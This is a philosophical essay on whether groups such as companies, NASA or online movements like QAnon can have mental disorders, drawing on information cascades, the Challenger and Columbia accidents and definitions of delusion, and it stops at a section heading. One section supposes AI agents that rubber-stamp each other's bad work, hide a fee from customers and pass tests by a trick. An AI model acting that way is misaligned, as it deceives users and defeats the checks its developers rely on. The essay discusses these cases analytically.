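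1. Every disorder has a bearer, and the bearer of a collective disorder is the group.
2. Some groups have mental states of their own, such as beliefs and goals.
3. The processes that produce those states can fail to do what they are for.
4. Such a failure can harm the group.
5. Nothing in the concept of a disorder requires the bearer to be a single organism.

If all five are true, a group can have a psychiatric disorder, even if none ever has.

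Saying that the group itself has the disorder avoids the puzzle of how an illness can exist between people, but it also shifts the question from relationships to group agents. Two people who quarrel every evening may have no joint plans or opinions, and so may not form a group agent. The argument would then apply more readily to the board of a bank than to the couples whom First wanted to treat. *Pathologies of Collective Recognition*, an article about how people acknowledge one another's standing, makes a similar distinction between systemic and agential pathologies. The pathology is systemic if a workplace's customs lead everybody to ignore the cleaners, and agential if the group itself does something wrong, as when a town council refuses to register a minority's marriages.

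The claim that groups have their own mental states depends on the case for group agency. *Groups as fictional agents* applies the rule that we should attribute no more intelligence to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. If the members' beliefs explain everything a company does, the group mind that Hoffman treats as a patient does not exist.

Whether only an organism can have a mental disorder depends on what we take medicine to be about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychiatry* describes a strong version of the medical model, on which genuine mental illnesses are destructive processes in biological systems. On this view, no company could be mentally ill. A minimal version treats disorders as symptoms that occur together and makes no claim about their cause, so it doesn't rule out disorders in groups. In *From “What is disorder?” to Heidegger & Explanatory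 Pluralism*, a discussion with Aftab (2020), James Barnes asks why we must locate a disorder inside the organism if its content concerns the self, other people and the world. *Mental disorders are not brain disorders* probably helps Hoffman less, because it moves the focus from the brain to the person, whose felt experience it considers crucial to diagnosis, and a company probably has no felt experience.

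The hardest premise is that a group's processes can fail to do what they are *for*. Some psychiatrists now describe depression as a network of symptoms that keep one another going, without a single hidden cause. A person sleeps badly, falls behind at work, worries about it, and sleeps worse. This model suits groups well because it doesn't require finding a broken organ. A shop that loses customers may dismiss staff, serve the remaining customers more slowly, and lose those as well. But a thriving shop also has a feedback loop, since its profits pay for better staff, who attract more customers. A feedback loop can therefore explain why a condition lasts, but we need a further standard to call it a disorder.

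### Where a standard for a society could come from

At the end of *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), Sigmund Freud asked whether some civilisations, or possibly all of mankind, might have become neurotic. He did not think the idea absurd, but he warned that it was only an analogy and that a group neurosis would be especially hard to diagnose. A doctor who calls one person neurotic starts from the contrast between the patient and the people around her, whom he assumes to be normal. If everybody in a society has the same neurosis, that contrast disappears and the doctor needs another standard. Freud added that even a correct diagnosis would be of little use, because nobody has the authority to impose treatment on a whole society.

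His difficulty is much smaller for companies, because there are many of them. We can also compare a group with its own past, as doctors do when a quiet man suddenly becomes talkative and stops sleeping. A regulator might notice that a firm which used to answer safety warnings within a week now takes three months. This may not be a change for the worse, since the firm may have started to investigate the warnings properly.

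Georges Canguilhem, a French physician and philosopher, thought the problem went deeper than a lack of comparisons. In a 1955 lecture on regulation in organisms and societies, he argued that a living body has a built-in norm. It keeps its temperature and blood sugar steady without anyone deciding what they should be. Doctors may therefore disagree about what is wrong with a patient, but everyone agrees that the aim is health. In politics, people often agree that there is too much crime or poverty but disagree about what a good society would look like. A society has no built-in norm, so its members have to choose one and maintain it through institutions.

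The example of central banks supports Canguilhem's point that the norm comes from outside, even though they regulate inflation much as the body regulates its temperature. A government can raise the inflation target from 2 to 3 per cent, and the bank will then aim for 3 without being any sicker or healthier, whereas no doctor could decide that a healthy body temperature is 45°C. An outside norm may still be good enough for an institution with a narrow task, such as a court or a central bank, because we can check whether it does that task, but a whole society has no task on which everyone agrees.

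In *The Sane Society* (1955), the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued that human nature gives all people certain needs, such as ties to others and a sense of identity, and that a society is sane to the extent that it meets them. A trait can therefore be a defect even if nearly everyone has it, which Fromm called the "pathology of normalcy". This would answer Freud, because the doctor could judge people against human needs instead of against their neighbours.

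People dispute any such list of needs. Even if we accept Fromm's list, the victims in his account are the society's members. A society that makes people anxious is not thereby anxious, just as a factory that poisons its workers is not itself poisoned. Fromm's argument supports the important claim that societies can make people ill, but that claim is different from premise 2.

Kesner (2018), in *Mental Ill-Health and the Epidemiology of Representations*, tries to make part of Fromm's idea usable in psychiatry. He first lists three faults in the tradition of diagnosing societies. The diagnosis usually serves a political agenda, most often criticism of capitalism. The evidence comes from the media, which favour bad news, so one writer could treat a German pilot who deliberately crashed his airliner as a symptom of an anxious and depressed society. Finally, psychiatry has little use for collective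 mental states because, as Kesner puts it, "there are no collective brains".

The agenda is easy to see in more recent proposals. The Psychiatric Times article *Are social psychiatric problems the responsibility of psychiatrists?* calls for a "DSM of Social Psychopathologies" for problems including racism, sexism, cultism, burnout and climate instability. These are all bad for people, but it is hard to think of one function whose failure would explain them all.

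Kesner proposes that we keep two notions of public mental ill-health: the familiar count of people with diagnosed disorders, and a changing property that emerges as people's minds affect one another. To explain how this property emerges, he borrows the anthropologist Dan Sperber's "epidemiology of representations". Someone turns an idea or mental image into a text, picture or story, which spreads and produces similar ideas and moods in many other people, who then make and share more such material. For instance, frightening news about a disaster can cause anxiety in people who were nowhere near it.

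Kesner's account does not require a collective brain, and moods and fears plausibly spread in this way. But the disordered collective state he describes is made up only of individuals: diagnosed patients, people with undiagnosed disorders, and people in a grey zone between normal and ill. A better survey could in principle count them all, and the result would still be a total of individuals. To show that this total leaves something out, he would need two populations whose members are equally vulnerable but in which different patterns of contact produce different amounts of illness. Even then, the pattern of contact would be a cause of illness, not something that is itself ill. Kesner himself says that the circulating images and texts have no agency of their own. His proposal could help public health officials decide where to intervene, for example by changing how the media report disasters,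 but it does not show that society itself is ill.

### The corporation as psychopath

Companies are better candidates than societies, because many of them are agents and there are many to compare. Joel Bakan, a Canadian law professor, made the best-known diagnosis in his 2004 book *The Corporation*, which has a companion documentary. The law treats a corporation as a person and, according to Bakan, requires its managers to put the shareholders' gain above everything else. He argues that a person who behaved like this would be a psychopath. The documentary goes through a checklist of symptoms, such as callousness, deceit and an inability to feel guilt, and illustrates each with corporate misconduct.

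Robert Hare, the psychologist who devised the standard checklist for psychopathy, went through the traits with Bakan and agreed that many fit, but he later objected to the general conclusion. In *Snakes in Suits* (2006), he and Paul Babiak complained that the diagnosis relied on carefully selected companies, which is like studying the most dangerous criminals and concluding that all criminals are psychopaths. They expected some companies in a random sample might meet the criteria but most would not.

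The checklist itself is also hard to apply to companies. A trained assessor scores each of its twenty items 0, 1 or 2, based on an interview and records, and a common threshold for psychopathy is 30 out of 40. Several items, including those on short marriages and juvenile delinquency, make no sense for a company. Three others concern remorse, empathy and depth of emotion. If companies feel nothing, every company should get the full six points on these, including a charity that vaccinates children. Because most people feel remorse, its absence can help identify a psychopath, but it can't distinguish one company from another if no company feels remorse.

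Even a company that fitted the whole checklist might not be malfunctioning. Bakan attributes the callousness to the corporation's legal form and incentives. If these make all corporations callous, callousness is typical of the reference class and therefore normal by Boorse's definition. On Wakefield's account, a firm that leaves the public to pay for its pollution and passes the savings to its shareholders may be doing what led investors to create and keep such firms. The firm itself also prospers, and the harm falls on other people. Bakan may be right that the incentives are terrible, but that is a criticism of the law rather than a diagnosis of the company. He may also overstate how much the law requires, since courts often leave directors wide discretion.

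The same doubt arises about people. The philosopher Justin Garson holds that at least some forms of madness are coping strategies rather than breakdowns. If psychopathy were such a strategy, Wakefield's definition would not count human psychopaths as disordered either. Companies and psychopaths could then be very much alike without either having a disorder.

It helps to compare three imaginary companies that each let a solvent leak into a river:

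| Company | Why the leak continues | Type of problem | Likely effect of a much higher fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its inspectors used to stop leaks, but since a merger nobody receives their reports | Disordered | Small at first, because managers do not know about the leak |
| B | Its founders never arranged for anybody to inspect the pipes | Badly designed | Small at first, for the same reason |
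| C | Its managers know about the leak and have worked out that paying the fine is cheaper than a repair | Harmful to others | Large, because the repair becomes the cheaper choice |

All three companies do the same damage, so we cannot tell them apart by the state of the river. We need to know how the company makes its decisions, and to tell A from B we also need to know its history. The company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise* could have belonged in any of the three rows. It would resemble A if its safety procedures had once worked, B if they never had, and C if its directors knew the risk and accepted it.

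Company A is the best case for premise 2. One of its processes had a clear job and stopped doing it, so the company now has a false picture of its own factory, which will cost it money. This is dysfunction and harm in a group agent, and it is more than a mistake because the company will keep missing leaks until somebody repairs the process. It is less clear whether to call this a *mental* disorder. Anyone who thinks a mental disorder requires experience will prefer "malfunction", and can still make every prediction in the table. Premise 2 therefore holds in a modest form for groups whose procedures have a definite job. The argument so far does not extend it to nations or leaderless movements.

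### AI agents and the norm in their instructions

Designed systems may seem to avoid Freud's and Canguilhem's problem, because somebody has written a *specification*, a statement of what the system should and should not do. Suppose one AI agent in a team writes software and another has to reject any software that fails its tests. If the second agent approves everything without running the tests, it is failing at its job, and we can know this without an evolutionary history or a class of similar teams.

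But the norm still comes from outside, and more than one party may set it. The model's developer may forbid it to deceive anyone, while the business using it tells it to hide a fee from customers. An agent that reveals the fee is defective by the business's standard but not by the developer's. If every agent hides the fee, the team meets the business's specification and still cheats people, much as company C does its sums correctly and pollutes the river.

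Specifications also tend to cover single agents. A developer may have written in detail how one agent should treat a user, but nothing about how a thousand agents should treat one another. If each agent is instructed to be cooperative, they may all end up approving one another's bad work. Each may have followed its instructions, and there is no written standard for the whole population by which to judge the result a failure. This case is closer to company B, which never had an inspector, than to company A.

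AI agents can present the same problem as the compliance office that satisfied regulators without catching fraud. A developer who wants working software may train an agent by rewarding it whenever its software passes a set of tests. If the agent learns to pass the tests by a trick, it is malfunctioning by the written specification. But if its function is whatever training selected, as a version of Wakefield's account would suggest, it is working properly. Evaluators have to choose between these standards before they score a group of AI agents for "collective pathology", because two evaluators who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts about the same agents.

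## How sound members can make a failing group

Premise 3 of the reconstructed argument is that some actual collective failures are disorders of a group agent. Butler went further and thought that only insanity could account for most of history. To test either claim on a particular event, we have to ask what sane people would have done in the same position. Quite often they would have done the same thing, for reasons each of them could defend.

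### Everybody at the wrong restaurant

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes a hundred people who each choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out believing there is a 51 per cent chance that A is better. Each has also had a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second person can work out his tip from his choice. It cancels her own, so she relies on the initial 51 per cent and follows him. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did. All hundred people eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

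An *information cascade* is a run of decisions in which each person sensibly copies earlier people and ignores their own private evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) works out how often such runs go wrong. Suppose that farmers decide in turn whether to plant a new crop, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each farmer has a private signal that is right two times in three, and sees what the earlier farmers did but not why. A farmer whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

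If the crop is in fact good, the first farmer plants it with probability 2/3. The second farmer plants it too if his own signal is favourable. If his signal contradicts her choice, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.

| First two decisions, when the crop is good | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both plant | 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) | 5/9 |
| Both refuse | 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) | 2/9 |
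| They differ | 2 × (2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2) | 2/9 |

If the first two farmers both plant, the third knows that the first signal was favourable and that the second probably was. Two plantings are 2.5 times as likely when the crop will be good as when it will be bad, while an unfavourable signal is only twice as likely when the crop will be bad as when it will be good. The third farmer therefore plants whatever her own signal is, and so does everyone after her. Similarly, if the first two both refuse to plant, everyone after them refuses too. If the first two make different choices, their signals must have been opposite, and the third farmer is in the same position as the first.

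Each new pair starts a correct cascade with probability 5/9, a wrong one with probability 2/9, and none with probability 2/9. The chance that ten farmers will decide without starting a cascade is (2/9)⁵, or about 1 in 1,800. Two of every seven cascades are wrong, so the group ends up wrong about 29 per cent of the time. If each signal is right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. Even when signals are right nine times in ten, the group ends up wrong 6 per cent of the time.

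A lone farmer who ignored her neighbours would be wrong one time in three, which is hardly worse than the farmers in the cascade. But if 101 farmers reported their signals independently and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. The farmers in the cascade have just as much evidence between them but use almost none of it.

None of them has made a mistake, and it might even help if one did. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a second person who slightly overrates his own signal and so never tosses the coin. His choice then reveals what he knows, which helps everyone after him. In the farmers' case, one such person would reduce the chance of a wrong outcome from 6 in 21 to 5 in 21. Changing the order in which people speak can also help. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the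 high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, so the junior judges could not simply follow the senior ones.

Cascades also occur where the stakes are high. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in the same survey that patients waiting for a transplant sometimes refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. A patient who sees only the earlier refusals has some reason to suspect a fault in the kidney, even though a string of sick people turning down a usable kidney looks perverse to an outsider.

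### How easily a cascade breaks

A cascade rests on very little evidence, however many people have joined it. After the first two farmers plant, the chance that the crop is good is 5/7, and it stays at 5/7 after a thousand more plantings because they add no new information. Suppose an agricultural college then publishes one unfavourable trial, no more reliable than a farmer's private signal. The chance falls to 5/9. If the next farmer's own signal is also unfavourable, it falls to 5/13 and she does not plant. Her choice depends on her own evidence again, so the farmers after her can learn from it. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that even a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private signal can break a cascade.

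A single leaflet should not end a delusion, in the psychiatric sense of a fixed false belief held against the evidence, so the two explanations predict different things when contrary evidence becomes public. In one New Mexico village with 84 growers, nobody was planting a new hybrid corn in 1945. By 1947, 60 per cent were, but by 1949 only 3 per cent were. The hybrid yielded three times as much, but the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. They clearly did not hold a fixed belief, but they may not have been in a cascade either, since each household could taste the corn for itself.

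In the laboratory, people break cascades less often than the theory predicts. *Fragility of information cascades* (Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which participants guessed in turn which of two states the experimenters had picked, using private draws that were right two times in three. Other participants saw these guesses before making their own, and had better draws, which were right four times in five. If everybody reasons perfectly, a better-informed person should always trust her own draw, however many guesses point the other way. But those whose draws contradicted a cascade guessed against it only a third of the time, and only 15 per cent of the time after five or more identical guesses. Participants also reported more confidence the longer the run was, because they were treating copied guesses as independent evidence.

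Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, ran sequences of up to 40 guesses and found that cascades were short-lived. Somebody with contrary evidence nearly always broke them, and the next cascade was usually correct. As in the other experiment, a run became harder to break as it grew. According to *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, groups outside the laboratory can recover in a similar way if enough people resist the popular choice and pick what is best. These people give others a reason to follow, until the better option takes the lead.

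These experiments show that stubbornness is a weaker sign of madness than it first appears. Participants with nothing wrong with them will stick to a false belief against good evidence if enough people seem to share it. Their mistake is to count copied guesses as independent evidence, and telling them how many of the earlier guesses were copies could correct it.

### When everybody knows and nobody stops

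More information does not always help. Suppose ten crews fish the same lake. An extra day on the water earns a crew £100 but does £300 of damage to future catches, which the ten crews share equally. A crew that goes out therefore gains £100 and loses £30, leaving it £70 better off whatever the others do. If all ten go out, each gains £100 but loses £300.

Every crew may understand this perfectly, so a scientist who publishes the state of the fish stocks may tell them nothing new. As with a bank run, the remedy is to change the rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 regulation barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter.

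Two states that arm because each fears the other are in much the same position as the crews. The Nation listed great suspicion of a neighbour's designs among the marks of national mania. But a government may be right to suspect a neighbour that is arming, even if the neighbour is arming only out of the same suspicion. Before calling the suspicion a symptom, an observer would have to show that it went beyond what the neighbour's conduct justified.

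### Crowds and tulips

Most people picture a mob when they hear of collective madness. Gustave Le Bon, a French writer, gave this picture its classic form in *The Crowd* (1895). He thought that a person in a crowd feels anonymous and invincible, catches the feelings of those around him, and becomes as suggestible as someone under hypnosis. Le Bon spoke of a collective mind, as many psychologists did at the time. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, their theories relied on such a weak notion of mind that they had little in common with other work on mental states.

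*The St. Pauls' Riot* (1984), by the psychologist Stephen Reicher, describes a crowd that was selective about its targets, whereas Le Bon's theory implies that a riot should spread to whatever is near. The riot broke out in Bristol in April 1980, after police raided a café. The crowd stoned the police and their cars and damaged a bank and some shops, but largely left homes and locally owned shops alone. After driving the police out of the district, it did not pursue them further, and some of those present directed the traffic. When somebody threw a stone at a bus, others disapproved and nobody copied him. Reicher concluded that people in a crowd act on the standards of the group they feel part of, rather than losing their standards. In this case the group was a neighbourhood that resented the police.

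Panic is also less common than its reputation suggests. *Everyone for Themselves?* (John Drury, Chris Cocking and Reicher, 2009) drew on interviews with survivors of eleven emergencies and found that strangers often helped one another, especially when the danger made them feel they were in it together. Both of these studies rely heavily on what participants said afterwards, and people may remember themselves as more principled than they were. A crowd that follows norms can also do terrible things, as when a lynch mob selects its victims. But that selectivity is hard to explain if the members have stopped thinking, and it gives an observer some idea of what they will attack next.

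The other standard example is the Dutch tulip trade. Charles Mackay, a Scottish journalist, wrote in *Extraordinary Popular Delusions* (1841) that people of every rank neglected their work to speculate in bulbs, and that the crash ruined many of them. The historian Anne Goldgar searched the Dutch archives for her book *Tulipmania* (2007) and found that the speculation was much smaller. The buyers were mostly prosperous merchants and skilled craftsmen, and she could show that only 37 of them had spent more than 300 guilders, roughly a craftsman's yearly wage. She found nobody who went bankrupt because of the crash. Much of Mackay's story goes back to moralising pamphlets of the time.

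Tulip prices did soar and collapse in the winter of 1636–37. The economist Peter Garber argued in *Famous First Bubbles* (2000) that the high price of a rare bulb made sense, because its owner could breed from it and sell the offspring, and that rare bulbs in later centuries lost value about as fast. He had more trouble explaining the final surge in the price of common bulbs. Economists still disagree about whether that surge was a bubble, but a few weeks of reckless trading among people who could mostly afford it is poor evidence that a nation went mad.

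### How Challenger came to seem safe

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of the booster rockets, had failed and let hot gas escape. The night before, engineers at the company that built the boosters had objected to launching in such cold weather, but managers at NASA, the American space agency, went ahead. A presidential commission found that O-rings had been getting damaged for years and that managers had apparently broken NASA's own rules. The public concluded that the managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

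The sociologist Diane Vaughan took up the case because she was looking for an example of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls picking the three most controversial apparent violations to study closely and discovering, in the thirteenth month of her research, that the managers had done what NASA's rules required each time. She then traced the booster programme from its start, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, and eventually concluded that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct.

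Her explanation is the *normalization of deviance*, in which people inside an organization come to accept as normal what outsiders would see as a warning. When a shuttle came back with a damaged O-ring, engineers reported the damage, studied it and judged it an acceptable risk. The next time, they compared any new damage with what they had already accepted, not with the original design. Each step was small, but after several years NASA was accepting damage that would have alarmed the same engineers at the beginning.

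The evidence at the time was also less clear than it seems now. Vaughan's *System Effects* points out that a flight with damage often came before one with little or none, which suggested that a repair had worked. Some incidents looked too unusual to happen again, and others happened so often that they seemed a normal part of how the shuttle ran. NASA did ground the shuttle for dangers it recognised, such as a cracked fuel duct. It had a four-level review to catch the rest, but the senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, so each level mostly confirmed what the level below had decided. Everyone had followed the procedures, which convinced them that the shuttle was safe.

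Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* recounts that before Vaughan's book appeared in 1996, most people blamed groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts for the sake of agreement. But the engineers voiced their doubts the night before the launch. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that they did not have enough data to persuade the managers. Vaughan also thinks that the managers' power over the engineers stifled what the engineers had to say. The slow drift explains why NASA demanded proof that the launch was dangerous rather than proof that it was safe. This explanation does not excuse everyone involved in the decision, but it does not require any of them to have been ill.

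In February 2003, seventeen years after the Challenger accident, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during the launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on 10 per cent of the flights for which there was visible evidence, and NASA had come to accept this as it had once accepted damaged O-rings. The managers responsible for the Challenger launch had moved to other posts or retired early after that accident. If they had been the problem, their departure should have solved it. NASA had changed its procedures as well, but its safety offices still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check.

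### A group that cannot correct itself

Someone could accept all of this and still call such a group mad. A doctor who diagnoses a delusion does not expect to find deluded nerve cells, so we can't infer much about NASA's sanity from the sanity of its engineers. On this view, a group is disordered if it repeatedly fails to notice and correct its errors, whatever its members are like.

This reply does not work for the farmers in the cascade or the fishing crews, who have no common goal or procedure and so do not form an agent that could be disordered. It works better for NASA, which had its own goals and a review process meant to stop unsafe flights. That process failed for years and did NASA great harm. The case is much like that of a company that has begun to leak solvent while its inspectors' reports go unread. NASA is therefore a reasonable candidate for premise 3, in the modest sense that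 a real group agent malfunctioned.

But part of the cause lay outside NASA. The Columbia accident investigators held that the White House and Congress, which set NASA's budget, had to take responsibility for their part in the accident. By Gert and Culver's definition, a condition is not a malady if it has a "distinct sustaining cause", something outside the sufferer that keeps it going, as prison does a prisoner's misery. NASA's failure was therefore not a malady if its reviewers would have caught the drift with more money and less pressure to launch.

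The reply also applies to groups that punish doubt. The Nation wrote that the crusaders' doctrine forbade them to discuss their chances of success, and that they hated anyone who tried to dissuade them as a heretic or an infidel. A crusader with private doubts therefore had good reason to keep quiet. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that this kind of conformity, unlike a cascade, becomes more robust as more people join. The group may be unable to change its mind even if most of its members already have. Whether this is a disorder of the group depends on whether the group is an agent, which is easier to show for a church or a party than for a crowd of pilgrims.

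As with the three leaking companies, the damage alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, but it can help to change only one thing and see what happens.

| What changes | Members are ill | Cascade | Incentive trap | Disordered group agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong contrary evidence becomes public | Little effect | The run breaks, though a long one may resist | Little effect, since everyone knows already | Little effect, because the group's own process discards or reinterprets it |
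| New members, same rules | Improvement | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement |
| New order of deciding, or new payoffs | Little effect | A new order helps | New payoffs help | Improvement only if the change reaches the faulty process |

The last column is the hardest to confirm. Before calling a group disordered and not just badly arranged, we would want to see it repeat the same pattern with a new problem, as NASA did with foam after O-rings. We would also want to see it resist repair without outside pressure to do so. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted something like this in 2003, when it warned that NASA would resist the changes it recommended. Vaughan found that NASA had undone some of the improvements it made after Challenger, but she attributes this partly to later decisions in Washington.

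In July 2005, on the first flight after the Columbia accident, the shuttle Discovery shed another large piece of foam, which missed the spacecraft. In earlier years, NASA would probably have studied a harmless loss like this and flown again. This time it grounded the fleet for almost a year. But the public and Congress were watching closely, so the grounding may have resulted more from outside pressure than from any recovery in NASA's own reviews.

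## Shared false belief and delusion in online movements

In October 2017, an anonymous internet poster who used the name Q and claimed to be a US government insider announced that Hillary Clinton would be arrested on the 30th. She was not, but Q kept posting for another three years. Q's followers came to believe that Donald Trump was secretly fighting a ring of powerful, Satan-worshipping child abusers. Their movement, QAnon, is one of the first examples people give of a mad group.

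Like most online movements, QAnon is a poor candidate for a group agent, so someone who calls it mad more likely means that its members are deluded. The psychiatric definition of delusion seems to fit QAnon well, except for the part about what other people believe.

### A definition with an exemption

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) quotes the DSM-5 glossary, which defines a delusion as a false belief, based on incorrect inference about external reality, that a person holds firmly despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. The glossary exempts beliefs "ordinarily accepted by other members of the person's culture or subculture", such as an article of religious faith. The ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, has almost the same exemption, as CISMeF's *ICD-11 code : MB26.0* shows.

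Suppose a man becomes convinced, without evidence, that his water company is putting a sedative in the supply, and nothing anybody shows him changes his mind. If he is alone in this, a psychiatrist may well call it a delusion. But suppose he writes about it online, and two years later 10,000 people belong to forums where everyone takes the sedative for granted. His belief is now ordinary in his subculture, so by the glossary he no longer has a delusion, although nothing in his mind has changed. The glossary doesn't specify how many believers this takes or whether a forum counts as a subculture. The psychologist Max Coltheart has asked whether a belief could still be a delusion if a whole community held it.

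*Couldn't Delusion be a Cultural Phenomenon?* (Zupin, Celoria and Rapisarda, 2021) reviews psychiatry handbooks from the mid-nineteenth century onwards. Until about 1970, most handbook writers who took a clear position accepted that people could share a delusion. Some also thought that colonised peoples with animist beliefs resembled psychotic patients. In 1980, the third edition of the DSM exempted beliefs ordinarily accepted in a person's culture or subculture from its definition of delusion. This came after the anti-colonial wars and the protest movements of the 1960s had weakened Western doctors' authority to decide what is real. Zupin and colleagues conclude that the exemption is a product of this history, not a scientific discovery, and they want psychiatrists to be able to consider "cultural delusions" in some cases.

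But people can adopt a good rule for political reasons. A girl whose whole village believes in demons learns about them the same way she learns that the earth is round, so we don't need to suppose that anything is wrong with her. If one man in a town of sceptics thinks that demons are attacking him, nobody taught him this, so we have more reason to look for the cause in him. The colonial diagnosis was wrong because the people it described got their beliefs in much the same way as the psychiatrists got theirs.

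The psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks the exemption partly protects psychiatrists from having to commit somebody for believing in voodoo, but also reflects something real about how people form beliefs. In his view, most people have no worked-out picture of the world and believe what their friends believe, or what seems respectable. His example is a hoax from the early 1990s, when the performance artist Sergey Kuryokhin argued on Russian television that Lenin had eaten so many mushrooms that he turned into one. Many viewers took this seriously. A group of Communist Party members reportedly asked their regional committee whether it was true, and an official replied that Lenin could not have been a mushroom because "a mammal cannot be a plant". Nobody measured how many viewers were convinced or for how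 long, so the hoax is weak evidence about most people.

If Alexander is broadly right, the number of people who hold a belief is a clue to why any one of them holds it, but it can mislead in both directions. A man with schizophrenia may pick up a popular conspiracy theory and hold it because of his illness, and a healthy recluse may reason her way to a theory that nobody else holds. The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers relied less on counting believers. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* explains that he distinguished true delusions, which we cannot understand from a person's life, from "delusion-like" and overvalued ideas, which fit the person's upbringing, culture and personality. This distinction is harder to apply than a headcount, but it takes the individual into account.

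Sharing a belief does not make it more reasonable, either. A man with Capgras delusion believes that an impostor has replaced his wife, probably because he still recognises her face but no longer feels the familiarity that used to come with it. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* argues that such intense, repeated experiences might make up for the lack of support from other people. A conspiracy believer has that support, but may otherwise have only a general mistrust of official sources to go on. According to the article, there is no formal way to weigh such experiences against social support.

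### How QAnon believers compare with deluded patients

The number of believers suggests that psychotic illness is not the main cause of these beliefs. *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* reports that 5 per cent of Americans described themselves as QAnon believers in August 2019 and 6 per cent in May 2021, a difference that could be due to chance. In two surveys, from October 2020 and May 2021, about a third of respondents agreed that elites in government and Hollywood were running a massive child sex trafficking racket. All estimates of psychotic illness are far below a third of the population, so most of these people must have come to believe the claim some other way.

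Conspiracy belief also tends to differ from paranoia in content. Roland Imhoff and Pia Lamberty (2018), in *How Paranoid Are Conspiracy Believers?*, found that the two often go together but concern different threats. Paranoid people tend to think that almost anyone may be out to get them personally, whereas conspiracy believers think that a few powerful people are deceiving everyone. Most of what QAnon followers believe is conspiracy belief in this sense, but a follower who decides that Q is sending coded messages to her alone has moved towards paranoia.

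Sharing a belief may also make it easier to live with. In *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals*, participants estimated how many people in their social networks shared their beliefs. Paranoid participants who assumed more agreement tended to be less distressed. Republicans who thought more of their contacts believed in QAnon also had fewer psychological problems, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. The apparent benefit of assumed agreement was no smaller for people whose conspiracy beliefs were more about themselves. These are correlations, so assumed agreement may reduce distress, or people who are doing well may have more friends and expect them to agree.

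Resistance to evidence is a matter of degree. According to the 2026 review *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, people who are more prone to delusions are also more likely to accept conspiracy theories about the pandemic and slower to revise their beliefs. But many conspiracy believers do respond to a good argument. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and give their reasons. A chatbot then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. However, most participants kept some of their belief, and the experiment did not include patients with delusions for comparison.

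Daily functioning does not cleanly separate the two groups either, though a clinician will want to know whether the belief takes up a person's whole day or has led her to lose a job or a marriage. CISMeF's *ICD-11 code : 6A24* describes delusional disorder, in which a person's feelings, speech and behaviour are typically unaffected apart from what concerns the delusion. Such a patient may go to work every day, and a QAnon follower with no disorder may lose her family over Q.

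### The Breivik case and extreme overvalued belief

In July 2011, Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in a bombing and a mass shooting. He believed that European governments were plotting to replace their populations with Muslims and that he was heir to the Knights Templar. One team of psychiatrists diagnosed him with schizophrenia. A second team found him legally responsible and wrote that he had "challenged the boundaries between law and psychiatry". Zupin and colleagues think that his beliefs met every criterion for a delusion except one, because other people shared them. The court agreed with the second team and sent him to prison. If it had accepted the first diagnosis, he would have gone to a psychiatric hospital.

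The American psychiatrists Tahir Rahman, Phillip Resnick and Bruce Harry think the first team made a mistake. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* describes the category they proposed after studying the case. An extreme overvalued belief is one that a person shares with others in their group and often relishes and defends. It becomes more dominant and harder to challenge over time, and the person may be so committed to it that they act violently for its sake. The three psychiatrists have since applied the term to the Oklahoma City bombing and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

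The category is useful to courts and police because it draws attention to growing commitment, which people can watch for. But it can't justify exempting shared beliefs from the definition of delusion, because its own definition also depends on whether others share the belief. If nobody had shared Breivik's view of Europe, the same conviction and growing commitment could have counted as a delusion. The category also applies to individuals, and most people who share such a belief never attack anyone, so we cannot infer from one killer how the rest of his movement will behave.

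### One ill person and a believer

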